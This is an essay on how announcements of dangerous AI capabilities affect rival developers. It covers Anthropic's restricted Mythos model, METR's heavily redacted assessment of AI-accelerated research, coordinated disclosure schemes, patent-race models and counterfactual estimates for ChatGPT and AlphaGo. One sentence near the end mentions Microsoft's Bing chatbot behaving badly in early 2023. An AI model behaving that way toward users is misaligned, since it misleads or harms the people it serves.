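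Anthropic's restriction did not last long. The wiki mythos.one dates the release of two models of the same class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to 9 June, and ChinaTalk also places Fable's first release in June. Many of Glasswing's partners had already been using the restricted model for several weeks by 7 April, when rivals learned what was possible, and the partners had about nine more weeks before Anthropic sold anything comparable to the public. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to another model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer safeguards than for ordinary users.

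### What METR could not publish

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

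Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had made sure it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the missing material correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published figures also leave plenty of room for disagreement. On Anthropic's main index of capabilities, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR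 included models from every developer, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. An outsider who finds the lower numbers more convincing cannot tell whether the hidden evidence rules them out.

A small difference in these estimates can have large consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public version was thus noticeably more reassuring. A competitor probably could not have used that concession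 to build a better model, so a rule that protects technical secrets can evidently also hide awkward doubts.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued that Anthropic had already passed the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Outside criticism can therefore still work when the critic has incomplete evidence,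 but here it relied on METR having seen the rest.

Members of the British parliament have also tried to see the redacted parts of the report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted version, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, adding that Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off.

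Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but said this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning added to his concern that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. His distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is a good one, and Anthropic had accepted it in METR's case. The company might reply that a few evaluators working on its premises are less likely to leak than a committee of politicians. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company also declined to submit its latest model for expert testing at a leading British AI safety institute.

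Despite the redactions, a competitor could still learn the main finding from the first page, which was that AI had probably helped one company double its rate of progress. That finding was evidence that such a speedup was feasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He also found it consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying, so close competitors may not have learned much. Removing the details may have made it harder for rivals to follow Anthropic's example, but the main finding could still give them a reason to try.

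### Telling some people but not everyone

The strongest reason for openness is that people can act only on dangers they know about. A bank can't look for weaknesses it has no reason to suspect, and a legislator can't easily justify a law against a threat that nobody will describe. The American congressman Ted Lieu said of powerful AI models that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Openness also lets independent experts catch a developer's mistakes, including exaggerated warnings. The case for silence is that attackers and competitors read the same announcements and may use them faster than a hospital or a parliament can.

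The value of silence depends largely on how soon rivals would have found out anyway. If several companies are months away from the same capability, silence gives defenders less time to prepare and hides little from competitors. If rivals doubt that the capability is possible, silence is more useful, which is why the Franck committee considered it for the atomic bomb. The choice also depends on what people can do with a warning. Software companies could repair the flaws that Mythos found. There is no similar repair for AI that speeds up AI research, so openness about it helps mainly by letting the public and its representatives decide whether to accept the risk.

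*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a way to warn defenders without telling everyone at once. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and based the scheme loosely on a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. The scheme covers AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, many of which also have defensive uses.

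Under the proposal, any developer, outside evaluator or independent researcher who discovers such an ability reports it to a coordinator, preferably an American government office created by Congress. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to organisations that can respond. For a biological danger, these might include a health agency and the companies that make DNA to order. This gives the defenders as long as possible to act before the public finds out. O'Brien and colleagues think this can succeed if potential attackers do not know that the ability exists or cannot get a system that has it.

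Their main example closely resembles Mythos, though they wrote it almost two years earlier. In it, a company discovers partway through training that a model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who informs the government's cybersecurity agency. Officials confirm the finding, the company protects the model against theft, and together they use it to find flaws to repair. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

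Anthropic did most of the coordinator's work itself. It was discussing the model with American officials, but it chose the partners and then announced the model's ability publicly. After that, it could no longer keep the ability secret from attackers and relied on keeping the model away from them. A private process could have preserved both secrecy and restricted access for a while, though probably not for long with so many participants.

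The proposal would also have to overcome the fears that keep companies quiet. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers worry about losing trade secrets through leaks, damaging their reputations and attracting regulators. Companies are also unsure whether competition law lets them share test results with each other. White's refusal to Byrne shows that at least the fear of losing trade secrets is still strong. Without a channel they trust, some discoverers may go public too early and alert the people they were worried about.

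Even a trusted channel would leave some of the conflict unresolved. Confidential reports help defenders, but the public still cannot judge the evidence, and a government that receives them may want the reported capability for its own spies or soldiers. Chinese companies would probably be no better off than they were under Glasswing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States could warn other governments that might be affected and try to assure them that it won't use the capability as a weapon, but even a friendly warning would demonstrate the capability to a rival government.

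Some of the secrecy could at least be temporary. For flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that reveal almost nothing about it. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the codes and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A developer could do the same with redacted research and promise to publish it on a date when competitors would no longer gain much from it. Outsiders could then check both the evidence and the evaluators' judgment of it.

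### A delay in public

Anthropic's latest attempt at restraint is also meant to influence its rivals. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building it, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He was not responding to a particular incident. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, and that it wants other companies to delay as well.

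In 2022 Anthropic held back without announcing it, so competitors could not have followed its example. Competitors can copy a public delay, but they also learn from it that they have a chance to gain ground. In Haotian Ding's model of safety warnings, a rival may similarly take a warning as a reason for caution or as a sign that the prize is close. Amodei's delay gives rivals only a small opportunity, since a competitor that ignored him would gain about six weeks on one model, or somewhat more if he extends the delay. He said he might do so if safety work had not progressed enough by January (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

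The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic much either. It applies only to a future model, and customers can still buy the current ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, while it faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. Investors apparently did not expect competitors to gain much from a six-week delay.

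## When does news of success spur a rival, and when does it discourage one?

A company that hears of a competitor's success has to judge whether its own attempt would succeed, and how much success would still be worth now that the competitor is ahead. One judgement can be a reason to try while the other is a reason not to, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 250 if it succeeds. A company that gives it a 30% chance of success expects to get back 75, a loss of 25, so it stays out. Then a competitor shows that the project can be done. The company raises its estimate to 95%, now expects a profit of 137.5, and starts work. But suppose most customers will stay with whoever came first, so that coming second pays only 90. The company then expects to lose 14.5, and it stays out even though it is nearly certain it could succeed.

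A demonstration therefore encourages a rival by showing that the project is feasible, but discourages it by showing that someone else is ahead. With the full prize of 250, the company needs only a 40% chance of success to justify starting, so if it had already put the chance at 80%, it would have started without any demonstration. At a 95% chance of success, the prize for second place has to be a little over 105 to justify the project. But even a 10% chance of still coming first would raise the average prize from 90 to 106, making the project just worth starting.

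The example also assumes that a company loses nothing by staying out, which was not true for Google in 2022. A company that would lose 50 of its existing business by staying out, and could save it by entering, should enter even at an expected loss of 14.5. ChatGPT threatened Google's search advertising, so Google had a reason to follow even if it expected to finish a distant second.

### Announcements that put rivals off

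Economists have studied such decisions since the late 1970s in models of "patent races", in which firms spend money to be first with an invention. In some models a firm gains by announcing its progress and in others it doesn't, largely because the models differ in what the rival doesn't know.

In a model by the economist Choi, nobody knows how hard the first stage of the research is. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that one firm's early success in this model always helps its opponent, by showing that the stage is easier than it might have been.

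*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies news of a lead in a race between two firms. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win a patent, and both know from the start how difficult the work is. They choose how hard to work at every moment, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A firm can prove that it has made the first breakthrough without revealing how. Kocourek's examples include SpaceX's rocket launches and a Samsung video of a folding phone.

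If firms can see each other's progress, one firm's breakthrough discourages a rival that is still looking for its first, because that rival will probably lose, but spurs a rival that has already made one, because the two are now level. For example, solving Kocourek's equations with a discount rate of 0.1, and with the prize and the cost of effort both set to 1, shows the trailing firm's effort falling from about 0.35 to 0.25 when its rival pulls ahead. A leading firm's effort rises from about 0.47 to 0.70 when its rival draws level.

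In Kocourek's model, progress is secret, and a firm that makes a breakthrough must decide whether to reveal it. Revealing it discourages a rival that is still behind. But a rival that has already caught up, or does so later, will compete harder because it knows about the firm's breakthrough, and it will never announce its own. An announcement therefore helps the firm only if the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. Kocourek measures the difficulty of the research by multiplying the cost of effort by the discount rate and dividing by the value of the prize. Below about 0.11, firms never reveal a breakthrough, and above about 0.17 they reveal it at once. In between, each firm would like to reveal but prefers to wait for the other to go first.

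In Kocourek's model, a bigger prize makes firms more secretive because the prize is in the denominator. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) also found that very strong rewards for winning can discourage disclosure, though in their model disclosure passes on useful technology as well as news. AI companies compete for an enormous prize and often catch up with one another within months, so by this reasoning they should hardly ever announce their progress to frighten competitors. Yet they announce it frequently, presumably to reach customers and investors, whom Kocourek's model leaves out.

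Newer research combines the two kinds of news. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) summarises two papers from the same year. One is a later version of Kocourek's paper, written with Kováč, on when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In the other, Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that signal both that a project is feasible and that one firm has widened its lead, as in the example with a second prize of 90. They show that firms disclose a milestone when it discourages rivals more than it spurs them. If so, voluntary announcements are a biased sample, because firms tend to publish news that will discourage rivals and withhold news that would spur them. A leak or a rumour may therefore provoke more pursuit than a typical press release.

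Timing may matter as well. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) models a race in which neither firm knows how strong the other is or whether the project is feasible. A firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough and otherwise keeps it secret. A likely reason is that an early success suggests a strong competitor, while a late one mostly shows the rival that the project is feasible.

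Drug development offers some evidence from real firms, because they have to run clinical trials in stages and often publish the results. In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024), Yue Zhang hypothesizes that a competitor's interim success can either deter or encourage a firm, depending on how strong the competitors are. Zhang's data on individual trials show that some of these disclosures did deter firms from investing in the same therapeutic area. Finishing second is probably riskier for a drug company than for an AI company, though, because a rival's patent can keep a drug off the market, while an AI company can still release a chatbot after a rival does.

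### How close rivals cut corners

A rival that decides to compete also decides how carefully to do it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of a disaster that harms both states is one minus the winner's safety level. A state that loses the race but avoids disaster still gets some benefit, though less if the two states are bitter enemies.

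In the simplest case, both states know each other's capability and the better performer is certain to win. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead is completely safe. Its safety level falls to one half at a gap of 0.45, and to zero when the two states are level.

Public knowledge can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them but cut corners to win when they discover they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. In their main illustration, public knowledge is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6, on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. When luck plays a larger part,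 neither state gains much by cutting corners, so public knowledge is safer.

They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and people know how to turn effort into results. Much recent AI development fits this description, including o1, whose scores rose smoothly with more computing. Demonstrations that show AI companies are nearly level may therefore be among the more dangerous. Google's lower standards for releasing Bard are consistent with this, although it was responding more to a popular product than to a measured gap in capability.

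The historical cases in the paper are less convincing than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues present Sputnik as a public demonstration that showed the race was close and so made it risky. But the Americans launched their first satellite only a month or two ahead of an existing schedule, and the paper gives no evidence that they took less care. Its example of successful secrecy is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. No rival raced to match it, though it is not clear that any of its neighbours could have.

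Their most interesting case is a Soviet boast that failed to discourage the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". If a wide lead discourages rivals, the Americans should have given up. They built missiles faster instead, and by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that because the Soviet Union never showed what it had, the Americans, believing themselves behind, took risks to catch up. A simpler explanation is that the United States, like Google in 2022, expected doing nothing to be worse than coming second. American missiles also had priority for money and engineers before Khrushchev spoke, so his boast can explain only part of the build-up.

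A lack of news can also spur a rival. During the Second World War, the Americans did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and fear of a German lead helped drive their own project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

### A warning with two audiences

Haotian Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, developed a model that includes people who need protection as well as the usual two competitors. Laboratory A can warn the public about a danger, which lets outsiders defend themselves, for example by repairing software. Its competitor, Laboratory B, also hears the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research.

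Laboratory A knows three things that B does not: whether its tests have found solid evidence of a dangerous ability, whether its research is at an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to prepare a proper warning. Preparing one might require independent checks or removing details that attackers could use. If A has the evidence, it can publish it or stay silent. It cannot fake a warning, because anyone can verify the evidence.

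The warning describes only the danger. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so B can infer that A's project is more likely to be advanced. In Haotian Ding's numerical illustration, 20% of projects produce evidence of danger. Of these, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest.

B loses 3 units by speeding up, plus another 3 once a warning has confirmed the danger, because haste is then riskier. It gains 10 if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't. After a warning, B should therefore speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced. Without any news, speeding up has an expected value of −1.4, so B keeps to its planned schedule. If an inspector published the results of a randomly chosen dangerous project, the chance that A is advanced would be 70% and the expected value of speeding up would be +1, because the progress implied by the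 results would affect B's decision more than the confirmed danger.

But A decides whether to publish a warning, and an advanced laboratory has more to lose. If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. Suppose A gains 4 from publishing, minus the cost of preparing the warning. If B sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would publish only when preparation cost less than 1, while a less advanced one would publish whenever it cost less than 3. Most warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories. On seeing a warning, B would put the chance that A is advanced at about 44%, too low for speeding up to be worthwhile.

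If B never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would be 70%, and B would want to speed up. In the only equilibrium, B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, just often enough to keep its estimate of that chance at exactly 60%, where it is indifferent between speeding up and not. A laboratory whose warning would cost 3 to prepare then publishes if it is behind and stays silent if it is advanced, even though the evidence of danger is the same. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 18.18% of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28.28% of the others.

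In the model, both kinds of laboratory find equally serious dangers. But the most advanced laboratories probably find the worst ones, so their silence would harm the public more than these percentages show.

### How large a reward is safe?

In the illustration, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but if B responds by speeding up, that raises the probability by 4 points. When B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, this adds an average of 2.42 points per warning, so warnings still make an accident less likely. Their effect on overall accident risk is tiny because only about 4% of projects lead to a public warning.

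Suppose that a government pays laboratories to report dangers, or that warnings bring favourable publicity, so that A's gain from a warning rises from 4 to 7. More laboratories then issue warnings, and enough of them are advanced that B speeds up after every warning. Each warning now adds 4 points of risk and removes 3, so the extra warnings increase risk overall. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which laboratories can also report confidentially.

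| | Gain of 4 | Gain of 7 | Gain of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they have found | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
| Chance that a public warning triggers pursuit | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

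With public warnings only, the safest gain is about 2.5, at which B speeds up after 37.5% of warnings. If the gain is above 4.95, the world would be safer with no warnings. An official would have trouble telling from the published warnings whether the gain was above that level. All of them would be true either way, and the share from advanced laboratories would hardly change, from 60% at a gain of 4 to 60.87% at a gain of 7. The official would have to look at what competitors did next.

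Bobtcheff and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* about firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project. They found that a moderate subsidy for disclosure does the most good, and that policies that push every firm to disclose may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

In Haotian Ding's model, a warning is safer when it earns no outside reward. If A's only benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt A, it will publish only when that protection outweighs the added risk from B. Its willingness to publish is then evidence that the warning helps. But without a reward, the illustration has a second possible outcome, in which no laboratory warns anyone because each expects a warning to set off pursuit.

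When real companies issue warnings, they usually benefit in other ways too. Sam Altman called the presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and the announcement did bring Anthropic publicity and possible customers. Outsiders therefore can't conclude that the announcement reduced risk just because Anthropic chose to make it.

### The effect of a confidential channel

In the table's third case, A can report privately to defenders without B finding out. The private report reaches fewer people and lowers the probability of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. It is also worth slightly less to A, 3.75 instead of 4.

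This small sacrifice of 0.25 greatly reduces pursuit. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if B speeds up, so it will switch to the private channel once the chance of pursuit after a public warning exceeds 0.25 divided by 3, or 8.33%. If B pursued more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report privately, only less advanced ones would warn in public, and B would have no reason to pursue. About two thirds of the advanced laboratories that report still do so publicly. More laboratories of both kinds report, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the private channel.

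The result supports O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for a coordinator to receive such reports. It depends on the channel not leaking, which seems optimistic given that the early partners for Mythos included Google, an AI developer. Any company big enough to defend a large part of the world's software may well be one too.

Secrecy about progress can also make it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

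Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that breaks its restraint can build a bigger lead before the other notices, which makes cheating more tempting and restraint harder to sustain. News of progress is dangerous in Haotian Ding's model, where it tempts a rival to leave its planned schedule, but it is useful to rivals trying to hold each other to a slower schedule. A company that publicly delays its next model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, needs to see whether its competitors are doing the same.

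### Where real rivals differ

Haotian Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from any company's behaviour. The general pattern depends on several assumptions, and most of the episodes in this history violate at least one.

The model assumes a single rival, but at least half a dozen capable American and Chinese companies learned of Mythos. If ten rivals each had an independent 8.33% chance of speeding up, the chance that at least one would do so is about 58%. A low chance for each rival may therefore not be reassuring for the industry as a whole. In practice, each rival would also take account of the others, and a crowded field might discourage some of them.

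B must also have some hope of catching up. Otherwise news of A's progress would discourage it, as Haotian Ding points out, and the model would become one of deterrence, like Kocourek's. Companies may misjudge whether they can catch up. A rumour that somebody had solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not put OpenAI off, even though the first person to prove a theorem gets nearly all the credit. Nobody had published a proof, and an attempt took few of OpenAI's resources.

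In the model, Laboratory B also draws the correct conclusion from every warning and every silence. But Beria distrusted accurate reports about the atomic bomb for years, and Americans in the late 1950s greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. AI companies have seen so few warnings that they can hardly know how often advanced laboratories stay silent, so they may take a warning as stronger evidence of progress than it is. They would then pursue more often than the model predicts.

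Finally, the warning in the model contains no performance figures. Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning about Mythos, and METR's report on Anthropic gave estimates of how much faster the company's AI models were improving, so competitors could read about the progress directly instead of inferring it from the danger. A developer could come closer to the model by publishing the evidence of danger without the scores, although people may then find the warning harder to believe. The model does not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it as a product and was not warning anyone.

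A rival's actions after a warning may not be the kind of pursuit that raises risk. OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme a week after the Mythos announcement, but Haotian Ding notes that the programme had existed since February and that widening defenders' access is different from rushing to build a stronger model. Public records do not establish whether OpenAI changed its release schedule because of Mythos. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did with what it had already planned.

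## How much sooner did rivals move than they would have anyway?

OpenAI had planned to release its next large model, GPT-4, in early 2023, together with a few chatbots that would let people try it, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 *New York Times* article carried by Khaleej Times. In mid-November 2022 its executives changed their minds and gave employees two weeks to release ChatGPT, which was built on an older model. They hoped to collect feedback, and some feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. A June 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by Inside Retail, identifies the rival as Anthropic, which Sam Altman had heard rumours was working on a chatbot. Four people said OpenAI had at one point considered launching its own in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

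If OpenAI would otherwise have launched ChatGPT in March, the rumours brought the launch forward by three to four months. The two articles appeared more than three years apart and agree on the main points, though they rely on anonymous sources and may share some. They also give much better support to the old suspicion that Claude, though still private, prompted ChatGPT's launch.

### The wait for the next demonstration

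If a given demonstration had not happened, a rival would usually have learned the same thing from another. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the light bulb as an example of progress whose effect plausibly "washed out", because someone else would probably have invented it soon after Edison. A demonstration therefore seldom speeds up a rival's response by more than the time until the next comparable demonstration, provided the rival would have responded to that one just as quickly.

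Some advances would have taken much longer than others to happen anyway. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that people took up farming independently in at least five parts of the world but invented the phonetic alphabet only once. When several groups reach a result at about the same time, it probably would have come soon without any one of them.

Nobody can know for certain when another demonstration would have provoked rivals, so an estimate has to average over the possibilities. Suppose there was a 50% chance that one would have come 6 months later, a 30% chance of 12 months, and a 20% chance of 24 months. Rivals then moved an expected 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 11.4 months sooner. The 20% chance of a 24-month wait contributes 4.8 of those months, so people who agree about the most likely case can still disagree widely about the average.

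The rival might also have acted without any demonstration. If it would have started on its own after 10 months, the waits of 12 and 24 months both count as 10, and the expected shift falls to 8 months.

A demonstration is comparable if the rival in question would have learned the same lesson from it. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, but it flopped, and Meta withdrew another AI project, Galactica, after three days. Google could not have learned from either that millions of people wanted a chatbot.

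### When the rival's budget grows too

A demonstration may also persuade a rival to increase its spending permanently. Suppose the rival's project would take 60 months on the old budget, and the demonstration raises the budget by 10%, which makes the work go 10% faster. The table shows how many months early the rival finishes, with the same average wait of 11.4 months.

| | The next demonstration would have raised the budget too | Nothing else would have raised the budget |
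|---|---|---|
| The rival had not started | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| The rival was already at work | 1.0 | 5.5 |

With the larger budget, the project takes 54.5 months instead of 60. If nothing else would have raised the budget, the rival saves those 5.5 months in addition to any time gained by starting earlier. A 120-month project would save 10.9 months, so the time saved grows with the length of the project.

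If the next demonstration would have raised the budget anyway, the first one only brings the increase forward. A rival that was already at work then progresses slightly faster for 11.4 months and ends up about one month ahead of where it would have been. Ord makes the same distinction for human history as a whole. An "advancement" moves progress earlier by a fixed amount, while a "speed-up" makes it permanently faster. But if a speed-up would have happened eventually, causing it now is only an advancement, and he suspects that most speed-ups are like this.

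The example is generous to the effect of money, because a company that spends 10% more rarely gets 10% more done.

### A range for AlphaGo

In 2016, another Go program as strong as AlphaGo might have been years away, but Chinese officials could have become interested in AI without one. The Obama administration's first AI report came out in October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and China made AI a megaproject in February 2017. If the report alone would have led to that decision by February, AlphaGo did not speed it up. If officials would have needed eleven months after the report, as long as they took after the match, they would have decided in September 2017, and AlphaGo sped up the decision by seven months.

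The Chinese government's earlier AI programme ran until the end of 2018, 17 months after the State Council released its national AI plan. The government would probably have wanted a successor by then, which suggests that AlphaGo brought the plan forward by between zero and 17 months, most likely by less than a year. AlphaGo may also have made the plan more ambitious, which this estimate does not include.

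Ministries' 2016 budget requests and state laboratories' hiring plans would narrow this range. If spending on AI rose between March and October, before the American report, AlphaGo is the more likely cause.

### A range for ChatGPT

Google had to respond to ChatGPT in December 2022. Under OpenAI's earlier plan, Google would have faced a stronger chatbot in March 2023. That plan could have slipped, though, and a paid assistant might have spread more slowly. If a comparable demonstration had a 60% chance of coming after three and a half months, 30% after six months and 10% after a year, then ChatGPT brought Google's emergency measures forward by an expected 5.1 months. Those probabilities are rough guesses, but a much longer wait is hard to defend because OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 and Anthropic already had Claude.

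The shift for Google's chatbot may have been smaller. Pichai's guess that Google would have released one a few months later is ambiguous. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, that is roughly when Google opened Bard to users, so the shift was close to zero. If he meant a few months after Bard's release, the shift was a few months. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment" and mentions Bard's launch in March 2023. But GPT-4 came out the same month, so Google might have felt pressure to launch around then even without ChatGPT.

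A fair estimate is that Bard launched zero to six months sooner than it would have anyway. Google's launch calendar as it stood on 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, would mostly settle the question. Chip orders would also help, because companies place them well ahead and cannot change them later to fit a revised account. For the 20 or more products in Google's January slides, it would help to know when each one first had a team.

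### Did ChatGPT speed up AI as a whole?

Moving Google's plans up by a few months would not necessarily bring very powerful AI a few months closer. The best-known argument about this took place in January and February 2023 under Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. He defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more profitable. He thought other methods worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted this one once it mattered commercially. In a footnote, he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

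A commenter thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter credited ChatGPT's success mostly to the use of human feedback, and thought this method was far from inevitable because the only other company focused on capabilities to build its own version was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

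Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He wanted to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also objected that if people credited every notable AI event with so much influence, the effects would add up to far more than the actual change in investment.

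The commenter put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large technology companies spend internally. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, which Christiano was willing to accept. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money that ChatGPT attracted was more likely to go towards the most general and powerful systems. Another participant thought the investment total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. The $10 billion was a guess that the commenter had defended as a plausible part of the larger total, so a much smaller total would make it harder to believe.

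Christiano's estimate fits the table's case of a rival already at work. If ChatGPT brought a 10% larger budget forward by three and a half months, it saved about ten days. It could have saved several months only if it permanently increased spending in a way that GPT-4 would not have, or brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. The commenter worried about the second possibility, and thought a world with Google and Microsoft racing would be harder to regulate.

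They also disagreed about whether OpenAI could have made a successful chatbot without human feedback. When Microsoft's new Bing began behaving badly in February 2023, the commenter took it as evidence that the alternatives were not commercially viable. But the commenter was guessing about how Microsoft had trained Bing, and another participant thought Microsoft had done a poor job with a method that could work much better.

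Evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours Christiano's view of how soon the public would have discovered chatbots without ChatGPT. Pichai's guess of "a few months" and the plan for March 2023 both suggest it would have been soon. Neither shows how much permanent investment ChatGPT attracted, so the higher estimate could still be right.

### Would waiting have stored up a bigger jump?

Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods only postpones progress, because people go on underestimating AI and then invest faster when they discover their mistake. He thought this cancelled most of the benefit of delay. He would rather companies were already spending $10 billion to train a model when AI becomes dangerous than $1 billion, because lower spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he compared abilities that nobody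 has bothered to develop to "dry tinder" and argued that publishing what AI systems can and cannot do makes them safer on balance, even if it attracts investment.

Researchers call such a stored-up jump an "overhang". AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Cars with jet engines then broke it repeatedly for two years, but the record did not quite return to its old trend. AI Impacts suggests that governments seldom lift bans completely, and that investors and talented people move elsewhere in the meantime. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for the specialised chips that are supposed to keep improving during it.

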